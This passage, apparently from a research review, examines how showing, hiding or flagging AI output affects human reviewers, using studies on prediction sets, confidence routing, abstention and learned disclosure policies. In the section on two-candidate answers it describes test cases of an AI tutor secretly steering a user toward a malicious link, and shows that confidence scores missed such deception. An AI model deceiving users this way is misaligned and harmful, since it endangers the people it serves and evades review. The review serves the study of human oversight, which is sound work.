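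The later paper gives designers a way to keep harm below a chosen rate. Straitouri and colleagues used real people's decisions from two studies and found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. Another approach is to show sets of possible answers only where a policy predicts they will help.

The clearest evidence on missing answers comes from Zhang and colleagues, who asked 600 people to label photographs using any of 1,000 labels, which they could search freely. One group saw no AI output, and the others saw the AI's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set. The first two displays included confidence scores and the conformal sets were ordered by confidence, so all three displays revealed the AI's top answer. Overall, people were right 41% of the time without AI help and 63% to 66% of the time with it.

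The researchers also altered some photographs with blur, snow or frost to make the AI fail. The table shows the results for the hardest of these, in two groups of ten.

| What people saw | Group 1: right answer shown | Group 1: people right | Group 2: right answer shown | Group 2: people right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| Top answer | 0 of 10 | 16.9% | 1 of 10 | 40.9% |
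| Top ten answers | 6 of 10 | 36.3% | 2 of 10 | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 9 of 10 | 45.1% | 9 of 10 | 51.1% |

In the second group, the top-ten list missed the right answer on eight of the ten photographs, and people who saw it were 22 points less accurate than people with no help. The single top answer was wrong even more often but reduced accuracy less. People who see ten plausible labels may assume the right one is among them, while people who see one obviously wrong label may look for a better one. People who saw a single answer were more than twice as likely to explore the tree of other labels as people who saw either kind of list.

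Although the guarantee no longer applied to the altered photographs, conformal sets nearly always contained the right answer because they grew to an average of 30 labels in the first group and 91 in the second. People did no better with 91 labels than with none. Each group had only ten photographs, so the exact figures may not hold for other photographs.

### Two candidates from a language model

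Xu and colleagues tested a much shorter list. When GPT-5-mini had low confidence on a question, raters saw its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. The 1,886 questions came from nine sources and ranged from graduate-level science to whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 122 test questions.

| | No help | Two candidates |
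|---|---|---|
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% |
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

With help, people were about as accurate as the AI, which was right on 37.7% of these questions. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant only on questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, the 95% interval for the gain was −2.2 to +12.7 points. The AI was counted as wrong if its most common answer over 20 attempts was wrong, so the second candidate could still be right. The reported intervals imply that the difference between the two gains could be anywhere from about −2 to +26 points.

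Xu and colleagues interpret the pattern as over-reliance because people adopted one of the suggestions 61% of the time even when the AI was wrong. But people without help made slightly more errors on the same questions, so the suggestions did not increase over-reliance on average.

The candidates seemed to make raters' answers more alike. A majority vote raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2% when raters had no help, but only from 38.3% to 38.5% when they saw the two candidates. Voting can't cancel out mistakes that raters share. An organisation that relies on several reviewers per case would therefore gain about 3 points from the candidates, instead of the 10 or so that individual raters gained.

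Xu and colleagues also looked at individual questions where neither candidate was right. On 18 of these, most raters found the right answer anyway, often with the help of a candidate that was nearly right and easy to correct. On another 15, most unassisted raters had been right but most raters with candidates were wrong. Some of these questions involved tedious work, such as working through deeply nested logical expressions, and raters may have accepted a ready-made answer to avoid it. The counts leave out questions that both groups got wrong, so they don't show how often people recover from a list with no right answer.

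Order may matter even with two options. When people failed to adopt a correct answer on the science and reasoning questions, that answer was often listed second. Xu and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the first answer. If so, the list only partly hid the AI's preference.

In the team's other form of help, the AI split each question into smaller ones and passed some of them to people. This worked well for chains of facts but failed on all 17 deception questions. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split the case into ten questions about gardening, which the tutor was supposedly teaching, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The questions left out what the reviewer needed to consider, just as a shortlist can leave out the right answer.

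### Why confidence failed to find the AI's errors

With confidence-based routing, Xu and colleagues reached 69.3% accuracy on 952 questions, only four more correct answers than the AI alone. Perfect routing would have reached 77.8%, because people were right on 85 of the questions the AI got wrong. The routing rule sent nine of those 85 to people.

| Who was right without help | Questions | AI's average confidence |
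|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 81% |
| Only the AI | 266 | 77% |
| Only people | 85 | 65% |
| Neither | 211 | 52% |

The AI was least confident on questions that people also got wrong. A rule that sends people the lowest-confidence questions therefore gives them many that they can't answer. A higher threshold would send them more of the 85 questions where asking people helps, but also more of the 266 that only the AI gets right. Even the best threshold, chosen with hindsight, reached only 69.5%.

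Confidence was no help on the deception questions, which supplied 28 of the 85. On a standard test, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 50% of the time, the same as chance. Recalibrating the scores can't fix this, because they contain no information about which answers are wrong.

The type of case might be a better guide. In one of the deception datasets, people caught attempts to coax out someone's email address when the AI missed them, while the AI caught suspicious links that people missed. But these patterns come from a few dozen disagreements at most, and nobody has yet tested whether a routing rule based on them works on new cases.

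### Rank and score in forensic candidate lists

Fingerprint examiners routinely work from shortlists. A program compares a print from a crime scene with a database and returns the most similar prints in order, often with a score for each. The examiner then decides whether any of them match. *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) gave 23 examiners 3,680 such lists as part of their normal casework, after changing where the matching print appeared.

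According to a summary in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), fingerprint examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top of the list and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. The top candidate is usually the match in ordinary searches, so examiners have some reason to favour it. But favouring it is dangerous when the right person isn't in the database, because the top print may then be a similar one from an innocent person.

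Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 members of the public a photograph of a robber and the faces of three candidates, none of whom was the robber. The candidates had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, which the researchers had assigned at random. People rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the robber, at 4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the others.

The scores did not affect whom people picked, since each candidate received about a third of the identifications. But 110 of the 149 participants identified someone, and only 37 chose "none of them". Hiding the scores would probably not have prevented most of these false identifications, because the list contained only innocent faces. The highest score always appeared first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of score from that of position. Participants also did badly on an attention check, so trained examiners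 might behave differently.

Some fingerprint examiners have proposed removing the scores and shuffling the candidate list. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a service that is considering this, though the paper calls for more research first. The service's examiners already analyse the crime-scene print before they see any candidates. This keeps them from looking at a clear database print and then "finding" the same features in a smudged one. Analysing the crime-scene print first would be useful even when the right person is missing from the list, because the examiner has a record of what a true match must contain.

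Removing scores can also hide useful information about the software's uncertainty. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Those who saw only the software's verdict quickly became too willing to answer "match". The bias was smaller and slower to develop among people who saw a similarity score, and the researchers recommend always showing one. Their participants judged single pairs, where a score shows how close the verdict was, but in a list, scores also rank the candidates. A designer could shuffle the candidates and hide their scores, but still warn the examiner when even the best one is a weak match.

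## Disclosing only when the AI's confidence is high or low

Some disclosures depend on the AI's confidence, such as a warning that even the best fingerprint candidate is a weak match. Designers use several such rules, which are easy to confuse. All of them do more to address the AI's low-confidence mistakes than its confident ones. Even for low-confidence cases, the evidence is mixed. Volunteers judged wildlife photographs slightly more accurately when they were told that an AI had deferred to them but weren't shown its verdict. But hospital clinicians who got a similar message missed more needed treatments than they did with no AI.

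### Four confidence rules

Suppose a hospital has software that reads scans and gives each verdict a confidence score. The hospital could use the score in four ways.

| Rule | When the AI is confident | When the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict when confident | Reviewer sees the verdict | Reviewer sees nothing from the AI |
| Warning when unsure | Reviewer sees the verdict without a score | Reviewer sees the verdict and its low score |
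| Announced abstention | Reviewer sees the verdict | Reviewer sees a message that the AI is unsure, but no verdict |
| Confidence-based routing | Nobody reviews the case | A reviewer gets the case |

A common piece of advice is to show a verdict only when the AI's confidence is high. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a collection of interface guidelines, recommends that designers generally avoid showing results when confidence is low, provided they know that the confidence values correspond to the quality of the results.

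Announced abstention differs from leaving the verdict blank only in that the software displays a message that it is abstaining. Without the message, a radiologist who understands the software knows why the verdict is missing, but others may think the software failed or found nothing wrong.

Warning the reviewer when the AI is unsure hides the least information. The reviewer still sees every verdict, including those most likely to be wrong, and has to use the confidence score to avoid being swayed by them.

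Routing determines whether anyone reviews a case, but the hospital still has to decide whether to show radiologists the software's verdict on the scans it sends them. Radiologists who receive only the scans the software was unsure about can infer that uncertainty even if no one tells them.

### What a missing warning implies

Suppose an AI is right on 90% of 1,000 cases. It flags 20% of the cases as uncertain and is right on 60% of those.

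| | Cases | AI right | AI wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Not flagged | 800 | 780 | 20 | 97.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The flag covers four fifths of the AI's errors. But a case without a flag isn't neutral either:

P(AI right | no flag) = P(AI right and no flag) / P(no flag) = 0.78 / 0.80 = 97.5%

A sensible reviewer will trust an unflagged verdict more than they would if the system had no flags, because they would have to check 40 unflagged cases to find one mistake, compared with two or three flagged ones. The remaining 20 errors are among the unflagged cases, which the reviewer has the least reason to check.

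Flagging low-confidence cases can still be worthwhile when it leads the reviewer to miss more of the AI's confident errors, because the reviewer may catch more errors overall. Suppose the AI makes 100 errors, 80 in flagged cases and 20 in unflagged ones. Without flags, the reviewer catches half of the errors in each group, or 50 in total. With flags, the reviewer concentrates on the flagged cases and catches 60 of the 80 errors there, but only 2 of the other 20. The total rises to 62, while the number of confident errors caught falls from 10 to 2.

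The outcome is much worse if the confidence score is uninformative. If the AI flagged 200 cases at random, only 20 of its errors would be flagged. A reviewer who behaved in the same way would catch 15 of those and 8 of the other 80, or 23 in total, less than half as many as without flags. Confidence scores can be uninformative, as with the deception questions that Xu and colleagues used.

People draw conclusions from missing warnings. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, studied warnings on fake news headlines. In their mathematical model, a reader starts with some belief that a headline is true and updates it by Bayes' rule. Whatever that initial belief is, a warning lowers it and the absence of a warning raises it, because fact-checkers may have checked the headline and found it true.

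In one experiment, 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing various headlines. When no headlines carried warnings, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When three quarters of the false headlines carried a "FALSE" stamp, people would consider sharing 16.1% of those with the stamp and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. It was reasonable to infer that an unstamped headline was more likely to be true. Of the 20 unstamped headlines, 16 were true and four were false, whereas only half of all the headlines were true.

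Later work found the same effect with images. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users real and AI-generated pictures and labelled half of the AI-generated ones. The labels made people less likely to believe the labelled pictures and more likely to believe the unlabelled ones, though the second effect was only about a fifth as large.

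Pennycook and colleagues removed the effect by also stamping three quarters of the true headlines "TRUE", so readers could tell that nobody had checked the unstamped ones. This remedy doesn't fully apply to confidence warnings. An AI usually computes a score for every case, so there is no unchecked group, and marking the other verdicts "high confidence" would only tell reviewers what they could already infer.

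A missing verdict can also carry information about the right answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and the software is too uncertain to give a verdict for 40 of them and for 90 of the 900 healthy patients. A patient without a verdict then has about a 31% chance of cancer, compared with 10% for all patients. Reviewers who don't know how often verdicts are missing in each group can't make this calculation, and may assume that a missing verdict makes cancer less likely.

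### Announcing uncertainty but hiding the verdict

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested what to tell people about cases an AI has left to them. Their system decided whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The AI scored each photograph between 0 and 1, and the system deferred to people when the score fell within a middle range. The researchers chose the range that gave the highest combined accuracy while sending people about 1% of the photographs.

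On a test set of about 150,000 photographs, the system deferred 1,297 to people. The AI was right on 57.7% of these and 97.8% of the rest. The deferred photographs were harder for the AI, but by these figures they included only about 550 of its mistakes. No person would have seen the other 3,300 or so. Because so few cases went to people, the flag covered about a seventh of the errors, instead of the four fifths in the example above.

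For the experiment, 198 people recruited online each judged 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the AI was right on half. Each photograph came with one of four messages. (The last two figures in the table are calculations from the published averages.)

| Message | People right |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| AI deferred | 61.9% |
| AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| AI deferred, plus its prediction | about 59% |

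People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. The gain over no message was 3.5 points and statistically significant. Bondi and colleagues think the message made people expect a hard photograph and concentrate more, though they did not record how long people took.

The predictions lowered people's accuracy on photographs that the AI got wrong. People who saw only the prediction were right on 41.9% of those photographs, while the average for the other three messages was 50.6%, about the same as guessing. The deferral message therefore doesn't seem to have helped people much with the AI's mistakes, and most of its benefit probably came from photographs that the AI got right.

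Even by these figures, hiding the AI's prediction is better only if the AI is wrong often enough. Compared with no message, showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points where the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong. The two effects cancel out if the AI is right on about 63% of the cases. The AI was right on 57.7% of all the deferred photographs, so showing its prediction on all of them would have lowered overall accuracy by less than a point. If an AI were right on 75% of its low-confidence cases, showing its prediction might raise average accuracy, although reviewers would still catch fewer of its mistakes.

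The experiment's design may also have made the predictions more harmful than usual. Participants did not know that the AI had deferred on every photograph, so when they saw a prediction with no mention of deferral, they could reasonably assume the AI was confident, just as Pennycook's readers trusted headlines without a stamp. For the same reason, the group of photographs with no message isn't a clean unassisted baseline.

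### When clinicians saw "the model defers to you"

A more realistic test had a less encouraging result. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each has its own treatment, and a patient may have any combination of them, or none.

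Each clinician treated three patients without AI, then six with it. The AI scored each of the three causes separately. One group saw all the scores. For the other group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced every wrong prediction and a few right ones. A clinician in this group might therefore see that heart failure was likely and pneumonia unlikely, but see no score for the third disease.

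The table covers only decisions where the system withheld, or would have withheld, the AI's prediction. About 89% of those predictions were wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments, which may do more harm in these patients.

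The system used the true diagnoses to choose what to hide, so it chose better than any real confidence score could. Its poor result therefore can't come from bad choices about when to abstain. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had to tick a box confirming that the AI might or might not believe the patient had it. Clinicians may also have settled on the diseases with visible scores as the explanation because those came to mind more easily.

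This may be why the result differs from the one with photographs. Participants in that experiment answered a single yes-or-no question, and the AI's prediction was either shown or hidden. The clinicians saw part of the AI's answer, which may have changed how they interpreted the missing part. A system that withheld all its predictions for a patient whenever it was unsure about one disease would avoid this problem, but it would also hide many good predictions.

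Familiarity with such tools may limit the harm from abstention. When the AI abstained, missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, but by only 2 among the 78 who had. The study was not designed to compare these groups, and the experienced users were also more likely to be physicians. All the clinicians also treated the patients without AI first, so some of the change from the baseline could come from tiredness or practice.

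### What abstention does to later advice

Withholding advice on one case can also change how people treat advice on the next. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. They answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The AI always gave advice to one group, but showed the other "No advice available" on two of the middle four questions. The researchers measured how often people accepted its advice on the last two questions.

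In one group, the AI stayed silent on randomly chosen questions, so the results reflect people's experience of an AI that sometimes abstains, regardless of why it abstains. Participants in that group had read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help.

| Acceptance of later advice | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

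The experts were the about 30% of people who rated their own financial skills highest. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the drop among non-experts was not significant on its own. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention, so their response seems to depend on how expert they feel.

Abstention appears to have kept the experts from losing interest in the advice. When their first answer was wrong, experts initially accepted the advice at similar rates, 61% with abstention and 57% without. Later, acceptance was 67% among those who had seen the AI abstain but only 41% among those who got advice every time. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that people who trust their own judgment find it tiring to weigh constant advice. Experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate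 that this raised acceptance by only about 2 percentage points, so most of the effect needs another explanation.

All the advice in the experiment was correct, so it measured how receptive people were to advice but not how well they resisted errors. The experts who had seen the AI abstain also gave more right answers, but so would anyone who accepted more correct advice. If the same experts worked with the AI in the example above, which is wrong on 2.5% of its unflagged cases, they could also accept more of its mistakes. An organisation whose experts ignore good advice might welcome their becoming more receptive, but one that relies on experts to catch the AI's errors should first test how they respond to wrong advice.

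### Warning only about low confidence

Few experiments show a confidence cue only on low-confidence output. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest one, in which 120 people compared pairs of cars using a search tool built on GPT-3, an early language model. One group saw plain answers, a second saw red highlights on measurements the model had given a probability of 50% or less, and a third saw those red highlights plus green ones on the other measurements.

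Two of the three comparisons were easy, and all groups did well on them. The researchers set up the third so that the tool's first answer was often wrong but had low confidence. On this third comparison, 26% of people were right without highlights, 53% with red highlights only, and 58% with both colours. With about 40 people per group, the difference between 53% and 58% could easily be due to chance.

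The highlights worked by making people check. Among those who began the hard comparison by asking for the whole answer at once, 15 of the 31 with highlights made a useful second query, and the rest accepted the first answer despite the warning. Almost nobody without highlights made a useful second query.

This is good evidence that a warning can help people catch a mistake it marks. But it comes from a single hard question, and the tool marked most of the mistakes in red. The main worry about this design is that people become less careful about measurements without a highlight, and the experiment can't test that. To test it, researchers would need to include mistakes the tool is confident about and compare how often people catch them with and without warnings on other measurements.

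### Confidence scores on every case

Far more experiments have shown people a confidence score on every case, and people usually respond to it. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence made people's reliance on it better match whether it was right. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found that low confidence made people trust the AI less, agree with it less and take longer. High confidence slightly reduced their performance, probably because they relied on the AI too much.

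People don't always respond strongly to an AI's confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, found that the AI's confidence was not a good predictor of whether people switched to its answer. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a small test in which five medical experts saw uncertainty scores while classifying blood cells. They agreed with the AI in 12 of 30 responses where it was wrong, but the test didn't measure how they performed without the AI.

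Even when people respond sensibly to confidence scores, their decisions may not improve. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but made no better decisions overall. The cases on which the AI had low confidence were also hard for people, so those who rejected its advice had no better answer of their own. Similarly, people who saw no prediction for the wildlife photographs were right on 66.3% of those the AI got right but only 50.5% of those it got wrong.

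Reviewers are easier to sway on cases they find hard. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people solved visual reasoning puzzles and then saw an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, people adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least sure of their own, and 35.9% of the time when they were most sure. Bondi and colleagues also found that people conformed to the AI's predictions more when they were unsure. If people and AI tend to be unsure about the same cases, reviewers will see the AI's low-confidence verdicts when they are most likely to adopt them. That is a reason to hide those verdicts, although it is sensible for an unsure reviewer to follow the AI if it is still more accurate than they are.

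One part of a language model's answer can be much less certain than another. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people the same answers to eight hard medical questions, and half of the answers were wrong. A control group saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw either one score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or shading on each uncertain word.

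No display reliably improved accuracy. Shading words made people agree with the AI more. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers without changing how often they agreed with it. Scores for each step also led people to search the web less and open fewer of the links provided. They seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking, which is a serious drawback when the reviewer's job is to check.

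Too many warnings can also put people off. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared several ways to improve reliance on language models, and highlighting uncertain text was the only one that people rated below the ordinary display in every category. The researchers suspect that the highlighting created too much doubt. *Referential Uncertainty* similarly reports that hedged wording lowered people's confidence and acceptance without making them more accurate.

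### How far the scores can be trusted

All four confidence rules need a score that separates right verdicts from wrong ones, which language models often fail to provide. Villavicencio and colleagues kept answers from GPT-4o-mini without selecting for good uncertainty scores, because they wanted to reflect how current methods are often overconfident when the answer is wrong.

*HoT* (2025) describes a method that highlights the key facts in a model's answer. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash to rate its confidence in each highlight in other models' answers. It gave a high rating to 79.2% of highlights in right answers, but also to 73.0% of those in wrong ones. Low ratings were more useful, since they went to 6.0% of highlights in right answers and 13.8% of those in wrong ones. A warning on low-rated highlights would therefore mark those in wrong answers at more than twice the rate of those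 in right answers, but would still leave most of the highlights in wrong answers unmarked. These results don't directly measure how well the model judges its own highlights, and stronger models may do better.

Reviewers can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right over 50 rounds, with its confidence as the only useful clue. When the AI was overconfident, people accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but 19% by the last ten rounds. They adjusted just as well to an underconfident AI. But when high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern.

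The conditions for learning were unusually good because people found out immediately after each answer whether they were right, and the scores separated right verdicts from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of cases correctly. Neither experience nor recalibration can help much if wrong verdicts get the same scores as right ones.

Telling people that an AI is miscalibrated may not work well either. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), most people who got help with judging an AI's calibration noticed that it was overconfident or underconfident, and they trusted its predictions less in both cases. Trusting the underconfident AI less was a mistake, because its predictions were better than its confidence scores suggested.

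Confidence rules also make it harder for reviewers to learn from experience. If nobody looks closely at high-confidence cases, reviewers won't find out how often the AI gets them wrong. An organisation could regularly have people judge a random sample of those cases without seeing the AI's output. This would show whether the AI is still as accurate in high-confidence cases as reviewers assume. The sample would have to be large, since in the example above 400 unflagged cases would contain only about 10 mistakes.

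## Disclosing only where it is predicted to help the reviewer

Some rules show the AI's output only where they predict it will reduce the reviewer's errors. They differ from rules based on the AI's confidence, which indicates how likely the AI is to be wrong but not whether seeing its output would help the reviewer. In experiments, rules that predict the effect on the reviewer have mostly matched or slightly beaten showing the output every time. But they are designed to improve accuracy, and a reviewer can become more accurate just by agreeing with the AI more often, so these rules don't necessarily keep the reviewer's judgment independent.

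### Benefit is not the same as difficulty

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, call the predicted benefit the value of information. For a case with features x, it is:

value of information = P(reviewer wrong | x, no AI output) − P(reviewer wrong | x, AI output)

A positive value means the output should help, and a negative value means it should do more harm than good. A budget may also limit the share of cases where the reviewer can get help. The best policy is to rank cases by value and disclose from the top down, stopping when the budget runs out or the value reaches zero. A budget matters most when the help is expensive, as with a biopsy. An AI verdict costs little to display, though it still takes time to read.

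Suppose a team's cases fall into three groups.

| Cases | Share of all cases | Errors alone | Errors with AI output | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 10% | 15% | −5 points |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 15% | +15 points |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 45% | −5 points |
| All | 100% | 22% | 21% | +1 point |

Showing the output on every case hardly changes the total error rate, which falls from 22% to 21%. Showing it only on medium cases reduces the rate to 17.5%, because the team keeps the benefit on those cases and avoids the harm elsewhere. Showing it only on the hardest cases, on the assumption that they need the most help, would increase the rate to 23%. If the output could be shown on only 10% of cases, the rule would select only medium cases, and the error rate would be 20.5%.

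### Estimating the benefit

Nobody can observe a reviewer's error rate on the same case both with and without the AI's output, because someone who has seen the output can't then judge the case as if they hadn't. So a designer needs past cases that some people judged with the output and others judged without it. The designer trains one model to predict the errors of reviewers who see the output and another to predict the errors of those who don't. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated value of showing the output.

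Giacchetta and colleagues also predict reviewer errors separately for each possible right answer. Given an email, their software estimates the chance that it is a scam, the chance that a reviewer would miss a scam like it, and the chance that a reviewer would reject a similar but honest email. This is useful because AI output could help reviewers spot scams while also making them too suspicious of honest emails.

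The estimates depend on several assumptions:

- No unrecorded factor affects both which cases got help and how well people did on them. For example, a supervisor must not have given help only on cases that looked unusually bad.
- Every kind of case appears both with and without the output.
- The reviewers in both sets of records resemble each other and the people who will use the system.
- A reviewer's answer depends only on what they see for that case, and not on how often the AI has helped before.

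Random assignment takes care of most of these, but it can't guarantee that earlier cases have no effect.

A policy based on poor estimates can do worse than never disclosing, because it may show the output where it has overestimated the benefit. Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on this damage:

added errors ≤ √b · e − t · b

Here b is the share of cases on which the policy discloses, e is the typical (root-mean-square) error of its estimates, and t is the smallest estimated benefit at which it discloses. If the estimates are typically off by 10 points, t is zero, and the policy discloses on a quarter of cases, the policy can add at most 5 points of error. Raising t to 4 points lowers this limit to 4 points.

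### Replaying old answers

The team first tested the rule on recorded answers. For each case, the rule determined whether to count an answer given with help or one given without it.

One set of records came from 300 people who sorted emails into fraudulent and legitimate. People were right about 79% of the time on their own and 76% when they saw an AI's verdict, so full disclosure lowered accuracy. The learned policy did best when it could disclose the verdict on up to 30% of emails, reaching about 81%. That is only about four more emails sorted correctly, in a test set of 200, than with no disclosure. When the limit was 70% or more, the policy did slightly worse than never disclosing.

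For comparison, the researchers tried a rule that disclosed the AI's verdict where a classifier was least certain of the answer. Accuracy fell steadily as this rule disclosed more verdicts, and it was never higher than with no disclosure. The classifier's uncertainty identified the hard emails, but the AI's verdict didn't necessarily help reviewers with those.

The other records came from people who named the objects in 1,200 distorted photographs, either alone or with a prediction set. Full disclosure helped on average here, raising accuracy from about 77% to 85%. The policy reached about 86% with a budget of 90%, so there was little to gain from withholding.

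The photograph records came from two separate studies, so the people shown prediction sets might have been better at the task to begin with. To check this, the researchers looked at cases where the set listed all 16 possible answers and so gave no useful information. Accuracy on those was 77.1%, compared with 76.5% for people who saw no set on the same photographs. The small difference is reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the two groups were alike in other ways.

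### Letting software or people choose

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two live experiments with 545 people in total, each of whom judged 20 emails or 20 photographs. For some people, the learned policy decided when to show the AI's output. Others could request it for up to 6 or 14 items.

| | Emails, software chose | Emails, person chose | Photographs, software chose | Photographs, person chose |
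|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 82% | 83% | 80% | 77% |
| Advice followed | 85% | 96% | 91% | 93% |
| Items with help, low limit | 5 | 3.9 | 6 | 3.7 |
| Items with help, high limit | 9 | 6.4 | 14 | 6.0 |

The software's choices led to significantly higher accuracy on photographs but not on emails. The gain on photographs may have come from giving more help rather than from choosing better cases. With the high limit, the software gave help on more than twice as many photographs as people requested, and in the recorded answers help had raised accuracy on average. People also had a reason to request less help, since using fewer requests could break a tie for a bonus. No group received the same amount of help on randomly chosen items, which would have separated the two explanations.

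On emails, people followed advice less often when they hadn't asked for it. The researchers suggest that people value information more when they have chosen it. Another possible reason is that people ask for help when they are unsure, and unsure people are easier to sway. The researchers estimate that accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82% if the AI's verdict had replaced the person's answer whenever the software disclosed it.

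Following advice less often can help when the advice is wrong. When the AI's verdict on an email was wrong, people who got it without asking were right more often than people who had requested it, though they were right less often when the verdict was correct. The verdict was wrong in only 75 of 1,227 email judgments, so the evidence for this benefit is weak. The estimate of 85% also assumes that nobody corrects any of the AI's disclosed mistakes.

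When the software withheld the output, it displayed a message that assistance was "not required". This could mislead people, because the rule withholds output both when they should do well alone and when the output would make them do worse. A neutral message, such as "no AI output for this item", would avoid suggesting that the case is easy.

### Comparing the reviewer with the AI

Earlier policies were based on whether the reviewer or the AI was more likely to be right. This can lead to a different decision than the value of information would. Suppose the AI is right on 65% of hard cases and reviewers alone on 60%, but reviewers who see the AI's output follow it at the wrong times and are right on only 55%. Comparing the AI's accuracy with the reviewers' would favor showing the output, even though showing it makes reviewers less accurate.

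Noti and Chen (2022) used such a comparison in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, with 1,096 people who estimated how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. Each person first gave their own estimate. A policy then determined whether to reveal an algorithm's estimate, based on the case and both estimates. The researchers had trained the policy on 6,250 earlier human estimates to predict when the algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth than the person's.

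The table compares this policy with four alternatives. The score is the average of 1 − error², so higher is better. Low-risk defendants are those with an estimated risk of 30% or less. The last column measures how much the overall spread of people's first estimates differed from the spread of the algorithm's estimates.

| When people saw the advice | Score | Compliant defendants rated high-risk | Violators rated low-risk | Difference from algorithm |
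|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% | 0.92 |
| On random cases | 0.755 | 39% | 44% | 0.52 |
| Always | 0.770 | 38% | 42% | 0.32 |
| When the policy chose | 0.781 | 23% | 51% | 0.47 |
| Only when it was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 20% | 38% | 0.41 |

The learned policy beat constant advice even though it gave advice on only 37% of cases. In 74% of cases, it correctly predicted whether the algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth than the person's. The last row shows what a policy could achieve if this prediction were always correct, but in practice no one can know which estimate is closer before the outcome. The policies that Buçinca and colleagues trained had a similar advantage, because they had information about which of the AI's answers were wrong. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80 on this measure, slightly better than people with the learned policy.

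Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimated each person's ability more directly. Participants first judged whether 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. Software inferred rules from their answers, and participants could then edit the rules. For each new case, the software applied these rules to similar past cases with known answers to estimate the participant's chance of being right, then compared that estimate with the AI's confidence.

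The researchers tested three ways to use the comparison. The first displayed both estimates. The second made people answer first if they were more likely to be right than the AI. The third hid the AI's recommendation in those cases but still showed its explanation. People were right 75.8%, 76.7% and 75.4% of the time with these designs, compared with 72.1% when they worked alone and 72.0% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence on every case. Only the second design was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence.

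Hiding the recommendation significantly reduced agreement with the AI's mistakes, compared with showing its confidence. But when the software rated the person above the AI and the AI was right, people who couldn't see the recommendation were less accurate than people with either of the other two designs. When the software mistakenly rated the AI above the person, people saw the AI's wrong recommendation in full, and none of the three designs did better than the others.

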